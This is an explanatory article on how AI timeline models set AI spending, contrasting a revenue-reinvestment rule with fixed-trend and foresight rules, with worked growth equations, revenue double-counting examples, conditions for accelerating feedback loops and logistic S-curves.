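# AI spending funded from AI revenue: how the reinvestment rule works in timeline models and how much it delays full automation

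## What it means for AI spending to be paid from AI revenue

AI timeline models are sets of equations that forecasters use to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. That level is often full automation, the point at which AI can do every task that people do for pay. Most of these models start with what companies spend on chips and researchers. The chips and the researchers' ideas produce more capable systems, which can take over more of people's work. So the forecaster has to specify how much companies will spend in each future year.

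Some timeline models use a revenue-reinvestment rule, which sets AI spending in each period to a fixed share of what AI systems have already earned. In these models, full automation can't happen until customers have paid for the chips it needs. Other models let investors spend in expectation of revenue, long before it arrives. The two assumptions can give quite different dates for full automation. They are easy to confuse because both kinds of model contain a loop in which AI brings in money that is spent on more AI.

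### Why a timeline model needs a spending rule

Compute is the hardware companies use to train and run AI systems, and the calculations done on it. Training is the long calculation that turns data into a working model. Inference is the calculation the finished model performs each time somebody uses it. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

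Tom Davidson made this quantity central to his 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. He counts as cognitive anything that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so automating all cognitive work is somewhat narrower than full automation. In his example, one calculation with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. The effective compute in the largest training run is then the product of algorithm quality, calculations per dollar, and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

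An older forecast shows how much spending growth can matter. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" framework, spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows at 3% a year. Hardware and algorithms each improve at about 28% a year (all rates compound continuously). Effective compute therefore grows at about 84% a year at first and 59% once spending growth slows. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's 2023 study, applies both rates to a ten-thousandfold gap in effective compute, Davidson's best guess at the distance between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all. Crossing the gap takes 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one, a difference due entirely to spending growth.

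It is unclear whether AI spending will keep growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and expects the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. It warns that companies may cut back sharply if these investments don't generate revenue. Training compute, which has been growing fivefold each year, would then grow much more slowly, and further gains would depend more on algorithms.

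### Three families of rule

Timeline models use three kinds of spending rule. Any of them can also include a spending ceiling, the most an economy could or would spend on AI in a year.

| Rule | What sets this year's spending | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | Last year's spending, times a growth factor that the modeller chooses | Whether anybody earns money from the result |
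| Foresight rule | The returns that investors expect in all later years | Whether investors can really see those returns, and can raise the money to act on them |
| Revenue-reinvestment rule | What AI systems have already earned | Money from people who expect a payoff that has not come yet |

A fixed trend is the easiest spending assumption to write down and has been fairly accurate so far. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper about the gap between frontier models and cheaper ones, assumes exponential growth in compute spending for this reason, but notes that the pattern will last only if revenue grows fast enough with compute to justify the expense. A fixed trend leaves out that condition, so spending in the model would keep growing as before even if customers stopped paying.

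Under the foresight rule, investors weigh all future returns against the cost today. A big enough payoff in fifteen years can justify heavy spending now, even with no sales before then. The rule is standard in economics, but it is weaker here because it assumes investors have knowledge about AI that perhaps nobody has.

The revenue-reinvestment rule requires a definition of AI revenue but no forecast. AI revenue is what final customers pay for AI services, counted once. An AI company may pass part of that money to a cloud provider, which may pass part of it to a chip maker. Counting those payments as additional AI revenue would inflate the result.

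### One dollar round the loop

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), writes that compute leads to stronger models, stronger models lead to better products and wider adoption, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation."

As a made-up example, suppose a customer pays an AI company one dollar. The company spends 50 cents on running costs: electricity, support staff and the chip time used to answer the customer's requests. It puts the other 50 cents into new compute and research, so its reinvestment share is one half. For simplicity, assume it spends all of that second 50 cents on chips.

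One way the company can use the new chips is to serve more customers with its existing model. If each dollar of compute brings in 80 cents of revenue a year (the revenue yield), 50 cents' worth of chips adds 40 cents to the next year's revenue. The company spends half of that, 20 cents, on more chips, which add 16 cents to revenue the year after. The first chips keep bringing in revenue until they wear out or become obsolete, so the revenue from successive purchases adds up.

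Or the company can use the chips to train a better model, which brings in nothing at first. If the model succeeds, customers will pay more for the output of every chip the company owns, including old ones, and the revenue yield rises. If it fails, the 50 cents are gone. A timeline model has to include training because serving more copies of today's model brings full automation closer only by paying for the next one. It has to include serving too, because Davidson counts a task as automated only when there is enough compute to run AI in place of all the people who do it, and under the revenue rule that compute must also be paid for from revenue.

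Friar's figures fit this picture. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue, the current rate of sales scaled up to a year, grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, but this doesn't show that revenue paid for the compute. Outside investors could have paid for it, with revenue following once OpenAI had something to sell. Friar, who is responsible for financing the company, also says that more compute would have brought faster growth in customers and sales. That may well be true, but it would equally be a reason to raise money from investors without waiting for revenue.

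A rough calculation suggests that investors did pay for a large part of it. If Friar's last two revenue figures are year-end rates and revenue grew at a constant percentage rate between them, OpenAI took in about $11.6 billion in 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the company's research and development compute for that year at $8.3 billion and its inference at $8.0 billion, of which $4.5 billion served paying users. The paper relies on figures that the research group Epoch AI compiled from company statements and press reports. On these numbers, OpenAI spent about $1.40 on compute for every dollar of revenue, before any salaries. About 39 cents of that went to serving paying users, 30 cents to other inference and 71 cents to research and development.

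The shortfall had to come from outside finance, meaning any source other than AI revenue, such as share sales, debt or the profits of another business. Taken strictly, the revenue-reinvestment rule describes a company that outside investors have stopped funding, and OpenAI in 2025 was far from that position. The rule may still fairly describe some later year, when AI spending has grown too large for investors to fund without evidence of returns. It also gives a minimum level of spending, which a company could sustain if it lost outside finance but kept its customers.

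### Reinvestment by a planner with foresight

The word "reinvested" appears in models of a quite different kind. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, has a diagram resembling the loop above, in which AI and human labour produce output and part of it goes back into AI. But in GATE, a "social planner" sets the size of that part by choosing the path of saving and investment that gives households the most valuable consumption over time. In the baseline version, the planner foresees the future perfectly.

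The planner can also draw on world output, which is much larger than AI revenue. Suppose that in one year AI revenue is $100 billion and world output is $100 trillion. With a reinvestment share of one half, the revenue rule allows $50 billion of AI spending. A planner who foresees a large enough payoff could spend 1% of world output on AI, which is $1 trillion, or twenty times as much. Past AI sales don't limit the planner's spending, but other factors do. GATE, for example, includes costs of expanding too quickly.

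The two kinds of model differ in how spending responds to expectations and to sales. Suppose investors learn that full automation will be worth twice what they had thought, and nothing else changes. Under the foresight rule, spending can change the same day. Under the revenue-reinvestment rule, it stays the same until customers pay more. A bad year for sales cuts spending directly under the revenue rule, but under the foresight rule it affects spending only to the extent that it reduces available resources or changes what investors expect.

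This difference affects what one can learn from spending figures. Wachter and Wachter, in a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research paper, treat AI investment as evidence of how much growth investors expect from AI. That method makes sense if investors look ahead, but if companies were spending a fixed share of last year's sales, the same figures would be very weak evidence of anyone's expectations.

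### Where the idea came from

Economists have long studied firms that grow by reinvesting their profits, without loans or new shareholders. Such a firm can expand only as fast as its earnings allow, however good its prospects. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, which describes a whole economy, assumes that people save a fixed share of their income and that the savings become new machines. In models that follow Frank Ramsey's 1928 work, including GATE, a planner or a far-sighted household chooses how much to save. The revenue-reinvestment rule resembles Solow's assumption, with AI revenue in place of national income.

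The *catchup growth technical note* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives the fixed-share assumption in its simplest form. If machines can do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of machines. The stock's yearly growth rate is the share of output invested times the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus the depreciation rate. The share invested does not depend on expectations about the future.

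Davidson's 2023 model brought the loop into AI forecasting in a form that many people have since used or adapted. A slide from Davidson's talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, shows better AI automating more tasks, which has more economic impact, which brings more investment, which gives better AI. The model's spending rule works differently from the revenue-reinvestment rule that the slide might suggest.

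AI spending in Davidson's model depends on "wake up", the moment when the people who control large budgets grasp what AI could be worth. The best-guess trigger is the point at which AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for doing them in 2020. Davidson values the automation of 20% of tasks at about $10 trillion a year, so by the same arithmetic 6% would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year. The trigger depends on what AI could do, even if customers have not bought any of it, and the model ignores the lag between developing a system and deploying it.

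After wake-up, spending follows growth rates that Davidson chose. Worldwide spending on computing grows at about 22% a year, doubling roughly every three years. Davidson thought that chip production would limit spending more than willingness to pay would, so he looked at how fast industries expand when demand is very strong. The 22% is an average based on the revenue growth of the chip maker TSMC, the growth of munitions output in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The largest training run also takes a growing fraction of the world's computing, with the fraction rising at about 75% a year until it reaches a cap. (Other passages of the report give 72% and 110% for this rate, which suggests that the evidence fixes it only loosely.) Spending on the largest training run therefore grows at 97% a year at first, or a little more than two-and-a-half-fold annually,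 and slows to 22% once the fraction reaches its cap. Research budgets also grow faster, with the rate rising from about 4% to 17% a year for hardware and from about 20% to 25% for software. Worldwide spending on computing is capped at 10% of world output. Davidson describes the numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data."

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical summary, has an arrow marked "(Re) investment" that runs from output to the next period's capital and compute. Spending is a share of world output, so it grows faster when output does. If GDP growth rose from 3% to 7%, growth in training spending would rise by four percentage points. The model does not track AI revenue itself. In a footnote, Davidson says that the rise in investment could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenues or from impressive demonstrations attracting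 outside money, and adds, "I don't model either in detail". The 2023 rule is therefore best read as a fixed trend with a switch in it, loosely tied to GDP. It cannot represent a world in which AI can clearly do valuable work but the companies that build it still struggle to earn revenue from it.

Later models add some of what Davidson left out. GATE replaced the assumed growth rates with a planner's choice. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) wrote an equation for capital with an explicit reinvestment rate. They concluded that capital can become infinite in finite time only if new capital increases more than proportionally with existing capital.

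The published work most similar to the revenue-reinvestment rule is probably the economic part of the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). In that model, capability raises output, output pays for more compute and data, and these raise capability again. Output can be a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue, and the researchers think the loop within the firm is clearly under way already. They also borrow Solow's assumption that 1% more output brings 1% more new compute, as a constant reinvestment share implies.

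This loop speeds up if the product of two responses exceeds one: how much capability rises with training compute, and how much revenue rises with capability. Suppose 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises revenue by 3%. The product is 1.5, so growth accelerates even if the algorithms never improve. If revenue rose by only 1%, the product would be 0.5 and growth would slow down. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate these responses. They leave the economic loops out of their main calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the one in which AI improves its own algorithms.

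## Writing the rule as equations

The simplest version of the revenue-reinvestment rule holds the revenue yield constant, so a dollar of compute earns the same amount each year no matter how capable the models become. This assumption is unrealistic, but it shows how fast spending can grow when revenue is its only funding, and it makes common bookkeeping mistakes easy to spot.

### The growth equation

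Let K be the compute a company has in place, in dollars, valued at what the company paid for it. Each dollar of compute earns r dollars a year, so yearly revenue is r·K. Running costs take part of that and leave a share c. The company spends a share s of the remainder on new compute, which comes to s·c·r·K a year. Over the same year a fraction d of the compute wears out or becomes too old to be worth running. K therefore grows by s·c·r·K − d·K a year, and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

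g = s·c·r − d

The made-up company in the previous section reinvested half of all its revenue. Here that share is the product s·c, with c = 0.5 and s = 1. From here on, "reinvestment share" means s alone, the fraction of the money left after running costs that the company reinvests. Keeping s and c separate helps because they change for different reasons. For example, cheaper electricity raises c, while paying dividends lowers s.

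For a second made-up example, take r = 1.0, c = 0.6, s = 1 and d = 0.25. A dollar of compute earns a dollar a year. Running costs take 40 cents, the other 60 cents buys new chips, and 25 cents' worth of old chips wears out, so g is 0.35. The new chips start earning at once and their earnings buy more chips, so growth compounds within the year. K rises by about 42% a year and doubles roughly every two years. To triple K every year, the company would need g = 1.10, which requires r = 2.25. If r is below about 0.42, revenue is too low to replace the chips that wear out, and K shrinks.

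Because g is the difference between two fairly large numbers, modest errors in the inputs cause large errors in the growth rate. Lowering r from 1.0 to 0.8 cuts g by a third, to 0.23. Shortening the average chip life from four years to three raises d to 0.33 and lowers g to 0.27.

The 42% also assumes that the company reinvests each dollar as soon as it arrives. If the company instead waits until the end of the year and then buys chips with the whole year's money, K grows by 35% a year, and tripling requires r = 3.75. Anyone who uses one model's value of r in another should check which convention each uses.

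### Cheaper chips

K is in dollars, but training depends on the number of calculations, and a dollar buys more of them every year. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That estimate is adjusted for inflation, but K and revenue are not, so the figure to use here is 45%. In the example, spending eventually grows by 42% a year, so the company's computing power grows by a factor of 1.42 × 1.45, or about 2.06, each year. Tripling computing power every year would take r = 1.63, compared with the 2.25 needed to triple K.

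Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. If spending had grown by 42% a year throughout, purchases of computing power would have grown by about 50% a year in the first period and nearly tripled in the second. Epoch AI's estimate is based on peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip alone. AI investment also pays for servers, buildings and power connections, which may well not get cheaper at the same rate, so 45% is probably too high for a whole dollar of investment.

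Holding r constant while chips improve also means assuming that the price of AI services falls as fast as the cost of chips, which is roughly what one would expect under strong competition. If next year's dollar of chips does 45% more calculations and still earns one dollar, customers must be paying about 31% less for each calculation. If prices fall more slowly, r rises.

Falling chip prices also affect depreciation. When K is measured at purchase price, d covers only the chips that leave service. Measuring K at today's replacement cost instead requires a larger d, because an identical chip gets cheaper every year, and a larger r, because the same revenue is divided by a smaller K. Under steady growth, both conventions give the same g as long as r and d use the same convention.

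Better algorithms add to this. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which makes a unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Effective compute in the example would then grow about sixfold a year, with spending growth contributing only about a fifth of the continuous growth rate (0.35 of 1.82). That share understates the importance of spending, because companies under the revenue rule also have to fund algorithmic research from revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

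### One company or the whole industry

The growth equation can describe one company or the whole industry, but the two need different values. A company can raise its revenue by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the industry's revenue. A single company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but the industry can't, so Jafari and colleagues assume that compute and power cost more as buyers order more. A growth rate measured on one successful company is therefore probably too high for the industry. A timeline model may need both versions, one for the company that pays for the largest training run and one for all the compute needed for AI to replace everyone's work.

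The equation is also difficult to apply to a single AI lab, because a lab that rents its chips has no K of its own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The chips appear in the labs' accounts as rent, and a modeller who counts rent as a running cost may find almost nothing left to reinvest.

One solution is a separate rule for renters, in which next year's compute budget is a share of this year's revenue. Suppose a lab spends 80 cents of each revenue dollar on next year's rent and earns $1.50 in revenue for each dollar of rent. Its budget then grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, or 20% a year. The other solution is to treat the lab and its cloud provider as a single business that owns the chips and receives the customers' money. This is tidier for a model of the industry and removes one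 source of double counting.

### Counting each dollar once

Suppose, as a made-up case, that a customer pays $1.00 for an app that runs on a lab's model, and each company along the chain reports what it takes in as revenue:

| Company | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | $1.00 | $0.60 to the lab |
| AI lab | $0.60 | $0.40 to the cloud provider |
| Cloud provider | $0.40 | $0.20 to the chip maker |
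| Chip maker | $0.20 | nothing |

The four companies report $2.20 in total, but AI revenue is $1.00. A modeller can get the $1.00 either by counting only what the customer paid or by adding up what each company kept (40, 20, 20 and 20 cents). Using $2.20 in the worked example, with everything else unchanged, would make r 2.2 and g 1.07. K would then almost triple every year instead of growing by the correct 42%.

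Counting chip sales as AI revenue causes a worse problem, because under the revenue rule AI revenue pays for the chips. In the worked example, customers pay $1.00 for each dollar of compute, and the company spends 60 cents of it on chips. If the modeller counts those 60 cents as further AI revenue, another 36 cents go on chips, then another 21.6 cents, and so on. Customers still pay only $1.00, but spending on chips adds up to $1.50, so g becomes 1.25 and K grows three-and-a-half-fold a year.

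Published revenue figures differ widely, partly for this reason. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* reconciles an estimate of $1.478 trillion with one of $37 billion. Some of the gap comes from definitions, such as whether to include the full price of a device with AI features. Using filings and executive statements from 68 vendors, and removing overlapping sales, the paper counts between $63 billion and $73 billion as of May 2026. This is a minimum because many companies disclose little. Exponential View tried to solve the same problem by modelling more than 1,000 firms and removing repeated payments between them, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*.

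Labs also differ in how they book sales through a cloud provider. If a customer buys $100 of Anthropic's AI that way, Anthropic reports all $100 as revenue and treats the cloud provider's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI reported only $20 of a $100 sale made through Microsoft, and Microsoft paid for the compute. Adding up the two labs' revenues would therefore miss most of OpenAI's sales through Microsoft, and adding the cloud providers' revenues as well would count part of Anthropic's twice. A modeller who leaves out the sales through Microsoft should also leave out the chips that served them, so that the compute matches the revenue. Epoch AI thinks the choice could change its estimates of the labs' compute by around 10% to 25%.

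Another mistake would be to count cloud providers' receipts from AI companies as AI revenue, because some of that money comes from investors rather than customers. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute and had revenue of $4.5 billion. Even if it had spent all its revenue on compute, it would have needed $2.3 billion in outside finance to cover the rest.

### Revenue, profit and training

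Some models apply the reinvestment share to profit. In Jafari and colleagues' model, the company reinvests a share s of its operating profit before financing and pays out the rest. Operating and compliance costs also rise as AI becomes more capable, which would make c in the growth equation fall over time. Applying the share to profit is reasonable, but the modeller needs to know which costs have already been subtracted.

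Depreciation has usually been subtracted already. In the worked example, a dollar of compute earns 60 cents after running costs and 35 cents after both running costs and depreciation. If the modeller starts from the 35 cents and subtracts d again, g is 0.10 and K grows by 11% a year. If the modeller instead forgets to subtract running costs, g is 0.75 and K more than doubles each year.

When the company pays some money out, g depends on whether it replaces old chips before or after paying shareholders. Suppose s is one half. If the company replaces its old chips first and then divides what is left with its shareholders, g is half of 0.35, or about 0.18. If it first pays shareholders their half of the 60 cents, g is only 0.05. Accountants usually treat research as a cost of the year in which it happens, so a lab that spends everything it earns on training may report no profit. A rule that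 starts from reported profit would then wrongly put the lab's investment at zero.

The modeller must also decide how to treat salaries, because the reinvestment share pays for research as well as compute, and salaries don't add to K. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If a third of the reinvested money in the example went on salaries, K would grow by 16% a year.

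The revenue yield r also depends on how the company splits its compute between training and serving customers, because r is an average over compute that earns money and compute that doesn't. Suppose half the compute serves customers and earns $2 per dollar, so that r is 1.0. If the company cuts the serving share to a quarter to train a better model, r drops to 0.5 and g to 0.05. Growth stays near zero until the new model lets each dollar of serving compute earn $4. If the company stopped training and used all its compute to serve customers, r would be 2.0 and K would grow about 2.6-fold a year, for as long as customers kept buying the same model. In a version of the rule with fixed earnings per dollar of serving compute, growth is therefore always fastest when the company does no training.

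The training part is itself split between final training runs and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A modeller who lets the largest training run grow as fast as K assumes that all of these proportions stay the same.

### When the loop speeds up by itself

With a fixed r, growth is always exponential. Economists use elasticities to let revenue depend on capability. The elasticity of revenue with respect to capability is the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If revenue is proportional to capability raised to the power 0.5, the elasticity is 0.5 at every level of capability. A fixed r means 1% more compute brings 1% more revenue, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is 1.

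Suppose this elasticity is some other number, n, so that the compute added each year is proportional to K^n. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the possible outcomes for equations of this form. If n is between zero and one, K keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If n is above one, the growth rate itself rises, and K becomes infinite at a finite date.

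Changing n makes a large difference even over a decade. In this illustration, K starts at 1 and its initial growth rate, net of depreciation, is 0.35 per year. After ten years, K is 33 if n is 1, but only about 7.6 if n is 0.5. K becomes infinite after 5.7 years if n is 1.5, and after about 29 years if n is 1.1.

Nothing really becomes infinite, so Ord reads such a result as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take over before that date. He also shows that infinite growth would require the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero, which seems out of the question for a loop that includes building data centres and finding customers. The result is useful only for showing whether growth speeds up or fades while the equation still roughly holds.

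Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that covers algorithms, data and several kinds of compute. If its three terms add up to more than one, algorithmic efficiency grows at an increasing rate even if inputs from outside the loops, such as human researchers, don't grow. In the table, e(X→Z) is the elasticity of Z with respect to X. A is algorithmic efficiency, P is the pace at which it improves, C is capability, Y is revenue or GDP, T is training compute, D is data, E is compute for experiments, and I is compute for running AI systems that do research.

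| Term | Formula | The loop in words |
|---|---|---|
| Core | e(C→P) × e(A→C) ÷ [1 − e(A→P)] | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms |
| Indirect economic | e(C→Y) × [e(T→C) + e(D→C)] | More capable AI earns more, and the money buys training compute and data, which raise capability |
| Direct economic | e(A→C) × e(C→Y) × [e(E→P) + e(I→P)] ÷ [1 − e(A→P)] | Better algorithms make AI more capable, it earns more, and the money buys research compute, which speeds up work on algorithms |

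The divisor, 1 − e(A→P), accounts for the effect of past progress on further progress. If e(A→P) is zero, the divisor is one, and algorithms improve by the same absolute amount each year however good they already are. If ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, e(A→P) can be negative, and the divisor then exceeds one and shrinks both terms that contain it. The condition requires both e(A→P) and the indirect economic term to be below one. If either were not, its loop would accelerate on its own, and there would be no need to add the terms together.

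Made-up numbers can show how the terms combine. We measure capability in units of effective compute, so e(A→C) and e(T→C) are both 1, and we ignore data. We set e(C→P) to 0.5, e(A→P) to 0, e(E→P) to 0.4 and e(I→P) to 0.1. If 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.4%, the terms are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their sum is 1.1, so growth accelerates, although no single loop would be enough on its own. If 1% more capability raises revenue by only 0.3%, the sum is 0.95 and growth fades. If the revenue response is 0.4% but ideas get harder to find, with e(A→P) at −1, the sum is 0.75.

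The condition applies Solow's one-for-one link between revenue and new compute to compute of every kind and to data. In the growth equation, this means s and c stay constant, the company keeps dividing its money in the same proportions, and its purchases don't push up prices. The last assumption is doubtful for the industry as a whole. If chip makers respond to 1% more spending by raising prices 0.2%, buyers get only about 0.8% more compute, and the training-compute part of the indirect term shrinks by a fifth.

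Neither s nor c appears in the condition. Doubling the reinvestment share makes the loop run faster, but it can't turn a fading loop into an accelerating one because it doesn't change the percentage by which new compute responds to revenue. However, if the loop doesn't yet earn enough to replace its worn-out chips, a higher s can make it grow instead of shrink.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the core loop alone would accelerate if a one-point rise in an index of AI capability made AI research 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9%. The core term is therefore about 0.6 (9% divided by 15%), and the two economic terms would have to supply the other 0.4 to reach the threshold for acceleration. If training compute had to supply all of that 0.4, doubling training compute would have to raise revenue by about 32%, all else equal. The true requirement is probably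 larger, because the 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. It is hard to tell from company figures whether revenue responds that strongly, because compute, algorithms and customer numbers have all grown together.

The condition comes from a more general theory by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They treat the economy as a network in which progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They put the strengths of these effects in a square table, with one row and one column for each thing that accumulates. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, including those that pass through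 several sectors.

Their results suggest that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to take the economy over the threshold. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite output within six years. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to acceleration as automating one in final goods production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reaches a similar view by qualitative argument. It gives the loop through chip production about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 50% for software.

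These are conclusions about what could happen, and the 13% in particular depends on the strong simplifying assumption that abundant AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on the rest. Davidson and colleagues think that scarce human work is an important bottleneck in reality, although they also find that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome it. They add that an economy only just over the threshold might take many decades to reach very high output.

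Their model, like GATE, makes the whole economy's output available for reinvestment. The revenue rule counts only AI revenue, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be a small share of the value AI creates. A small share slows the loop but, like a low s, doesn't affect whether it accelerates, provided the share stays constant. The share may fall if competition pushes prices down as models improve. Suppose, in the made-up numbers above, that 1% more capability creates 0.4% more value but AI companies' share of that value falls by 0.1%. Revenue then rises by only 0.3% and the three terms add up to 0.95, so the loop fades, although it would accelerate if all the value were available for reinvestment.

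## Why the loop produces an S-curve

With a constant revenue yield, growth never stops. If the company in the worked example starts with $100 billion of compute and grows by 42% a year, its yearly revenue passes today's world output after about 20 years. Customers would run out of money, or of things they want to buy, long before then. In a more realistic version of the loop, somebody else has to fund the start because there is no revenue to reinvest yet. Growth then compounds for some years and levels off as paying demand runs out, so a graph of spending over time looks like a stretched S.

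### Seed money and the start-up threshold

If K is zero, revenue is zero and so is spending on new chips, so growth never starts. If the company has any compute at all and s·c·r is above d, its compute grows. Starting with less compute only means reaching each level later. At the example's growth rate of 0.35, a company that starts with a tenth as much compute stays about 6.6 years behind.

Real AI companies also have costs that don't shrink with the company, such as the researchers who keep its model competitive. Suppose these cost F dollars a year and come out of the money that would otherwise buy chips. K then changes by g·K − F a year, so it grows only if it is above F/g. With F at $10 billion and g at 0.35, the threshold is about $29 billion. A company with $40 billion of compute grows at about 10% a year at first, while one with $20 billion shrinks at an increasing rate and has no compute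 left after three and a half years. A company therefore needs enough seed money to last well beyond its first sale. The threshold also rises with F, so a company safely above it can fall below if frontier models become more expensive to develop.

Older work on how new products spread mostly left out this early phase of losses. Ziesemer's *Dynamic Oligopolistic Pricing with Endogenous Change in Market Structure and Market Potential* (1993) considers a firm that gives away free samples to make its product known. The firm would need credit to cover its early losses, and the paper drops the case as "an unnecessary complication". AI companies normally do have early losses to cover. A planner with foresight can invest before the revenue arrives. In Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times the level at the time of the announcement, while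 AI still produces little.

If s·c·r is below d, revenue doesn't replace chips as fast as they wear out, so no amount of seed money starts a lasting loop. In the worked example, a revenue yield of 0.3 makes K shrink by about 7% a year and halve in ten years. Investors can keep K from shrinking for as long as they keep paying, but the loop can sustain itself only if a better model or cheaper operation raises s·c·r above d. The yield needed also depends on how long chips last. *GATE* uses a wear-out rate of 0.3 a year, based on failures in a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. At that rate the yield must exceed 0.50, compared with 0.42 in the example.

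### A market that fills up

The simplest way to bring in limited demand is to let the revenue yield fall as compute grows:

K' = s·c·r·K·(1 − K/M) − d·K

K' is the change in K per year. M is the amount of compute at which the service is so abundant that customers would pay nothing for it. Each dollar of compute earns the full r when K is small and half of r when K is half of M. This is the straight-line demand curve of introductory economics, with compute in place of the quantity sold.

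Multiplying out the right-hand side gives (s·c·r − d)·K − (s·c·r/M)·K². The first bracket is the old growth rate g. Taking g·K outside leaves

K' = g·K·(1 − K/P), where P = M·(1 − d/(s·c·r))

This is the logistic equation, which Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations that outgrow their food supply. Starting from K₀, its solution is K(t) = P / [1 + (P/K₀ − 1)·e^(−g·t)]. Early on, K/P is close to zero and compute grows at the rate g. Growth in dollars per year peaks when K reaches half of P. After that, growth slows towards zero and K approaches the plateau P without passing it.

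P is lower than M because the company stops growing when all the money it reinvests goes to replacing old chips, which happens while customers are still paying something. In the worked example, d/(s·c·r) is 0.25/0.6, so the plateau is 58% of M. Suppose the company starts with $100 billion of compute. If M is $12 trillion, a number chosen for illustration, the plateau is $7 trillion.

| Year | Compute in place | Growth rate of compute | AI revenue that year |
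|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.10 trillion | 41% | $0.10 trillion |
| 5 | $0.54 trillion | 38% | $0.51 trillion |
| 10 | $2.27 trillion | 27% | $1.84 trillion |
| 15 | $5.14 trillion | 10% | $2.94 trillion |
| 20 | $6.59 trillion | 2% | $2.97 trillion |
| 25 | $6.92 trillion | 0.4% | $2.93 trillion |

Revenue peaks at $3 trillion in year 17 and then falls slightly, although compute is still growing, because the last trillion dollars of chips loses more revenue through lower prices than it gains through extra sales. Profit after depreciation is highest when compute is at $3.5 trillion, half its plateau level, and is zero at the plateau. A single owner who looked ahead would stop expanding at $3.5 trillion or earlier. Competing companies might well continue, since each bears only part of the price fall its chips cause. So a fixed reinvestment share can produce too little spending early in the curve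 and, at least for a monopolist, too much at the end.

The reinvestment share affects both how fast the curve rises and how high it goes. If the company reinvested half as much (s = 0.5), its early growth rate would drop from 0.35 to 0.05 and its plateau from $7 trillion to $2 trillion. It would reach half its plateau after 59 years, compared with 12 in the original example.

Economists derived S-curves from reinvested profits long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Ziesemer describes a 1981 model by Stan Metcalfe in which a monopolist adds a mark-up to its costs and supply grows in proportion to profits, so the product spreads along an S-curve. Other models in the same literature produce an S-curve without any financing constraint, because people hear of a product from those who already have it. Ziesemer calls the logistic curve "an empirically well-established relation" for new products.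 That is good evidence for the shape but hardly any evidence that revenue set the pace, since both mechanisms produce the same curve.

The market can also grow. Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, distinguishes the logistic law from the logistic curve, which is only one of the paths the law can produce. If M grows at a steady rate of 0.10 a year in the example, K settles at about 42% of M and then grows at M's rate instead of reaching a plateau. "Levelling off" here means that K's growth falls from 42% a year to about 11%.

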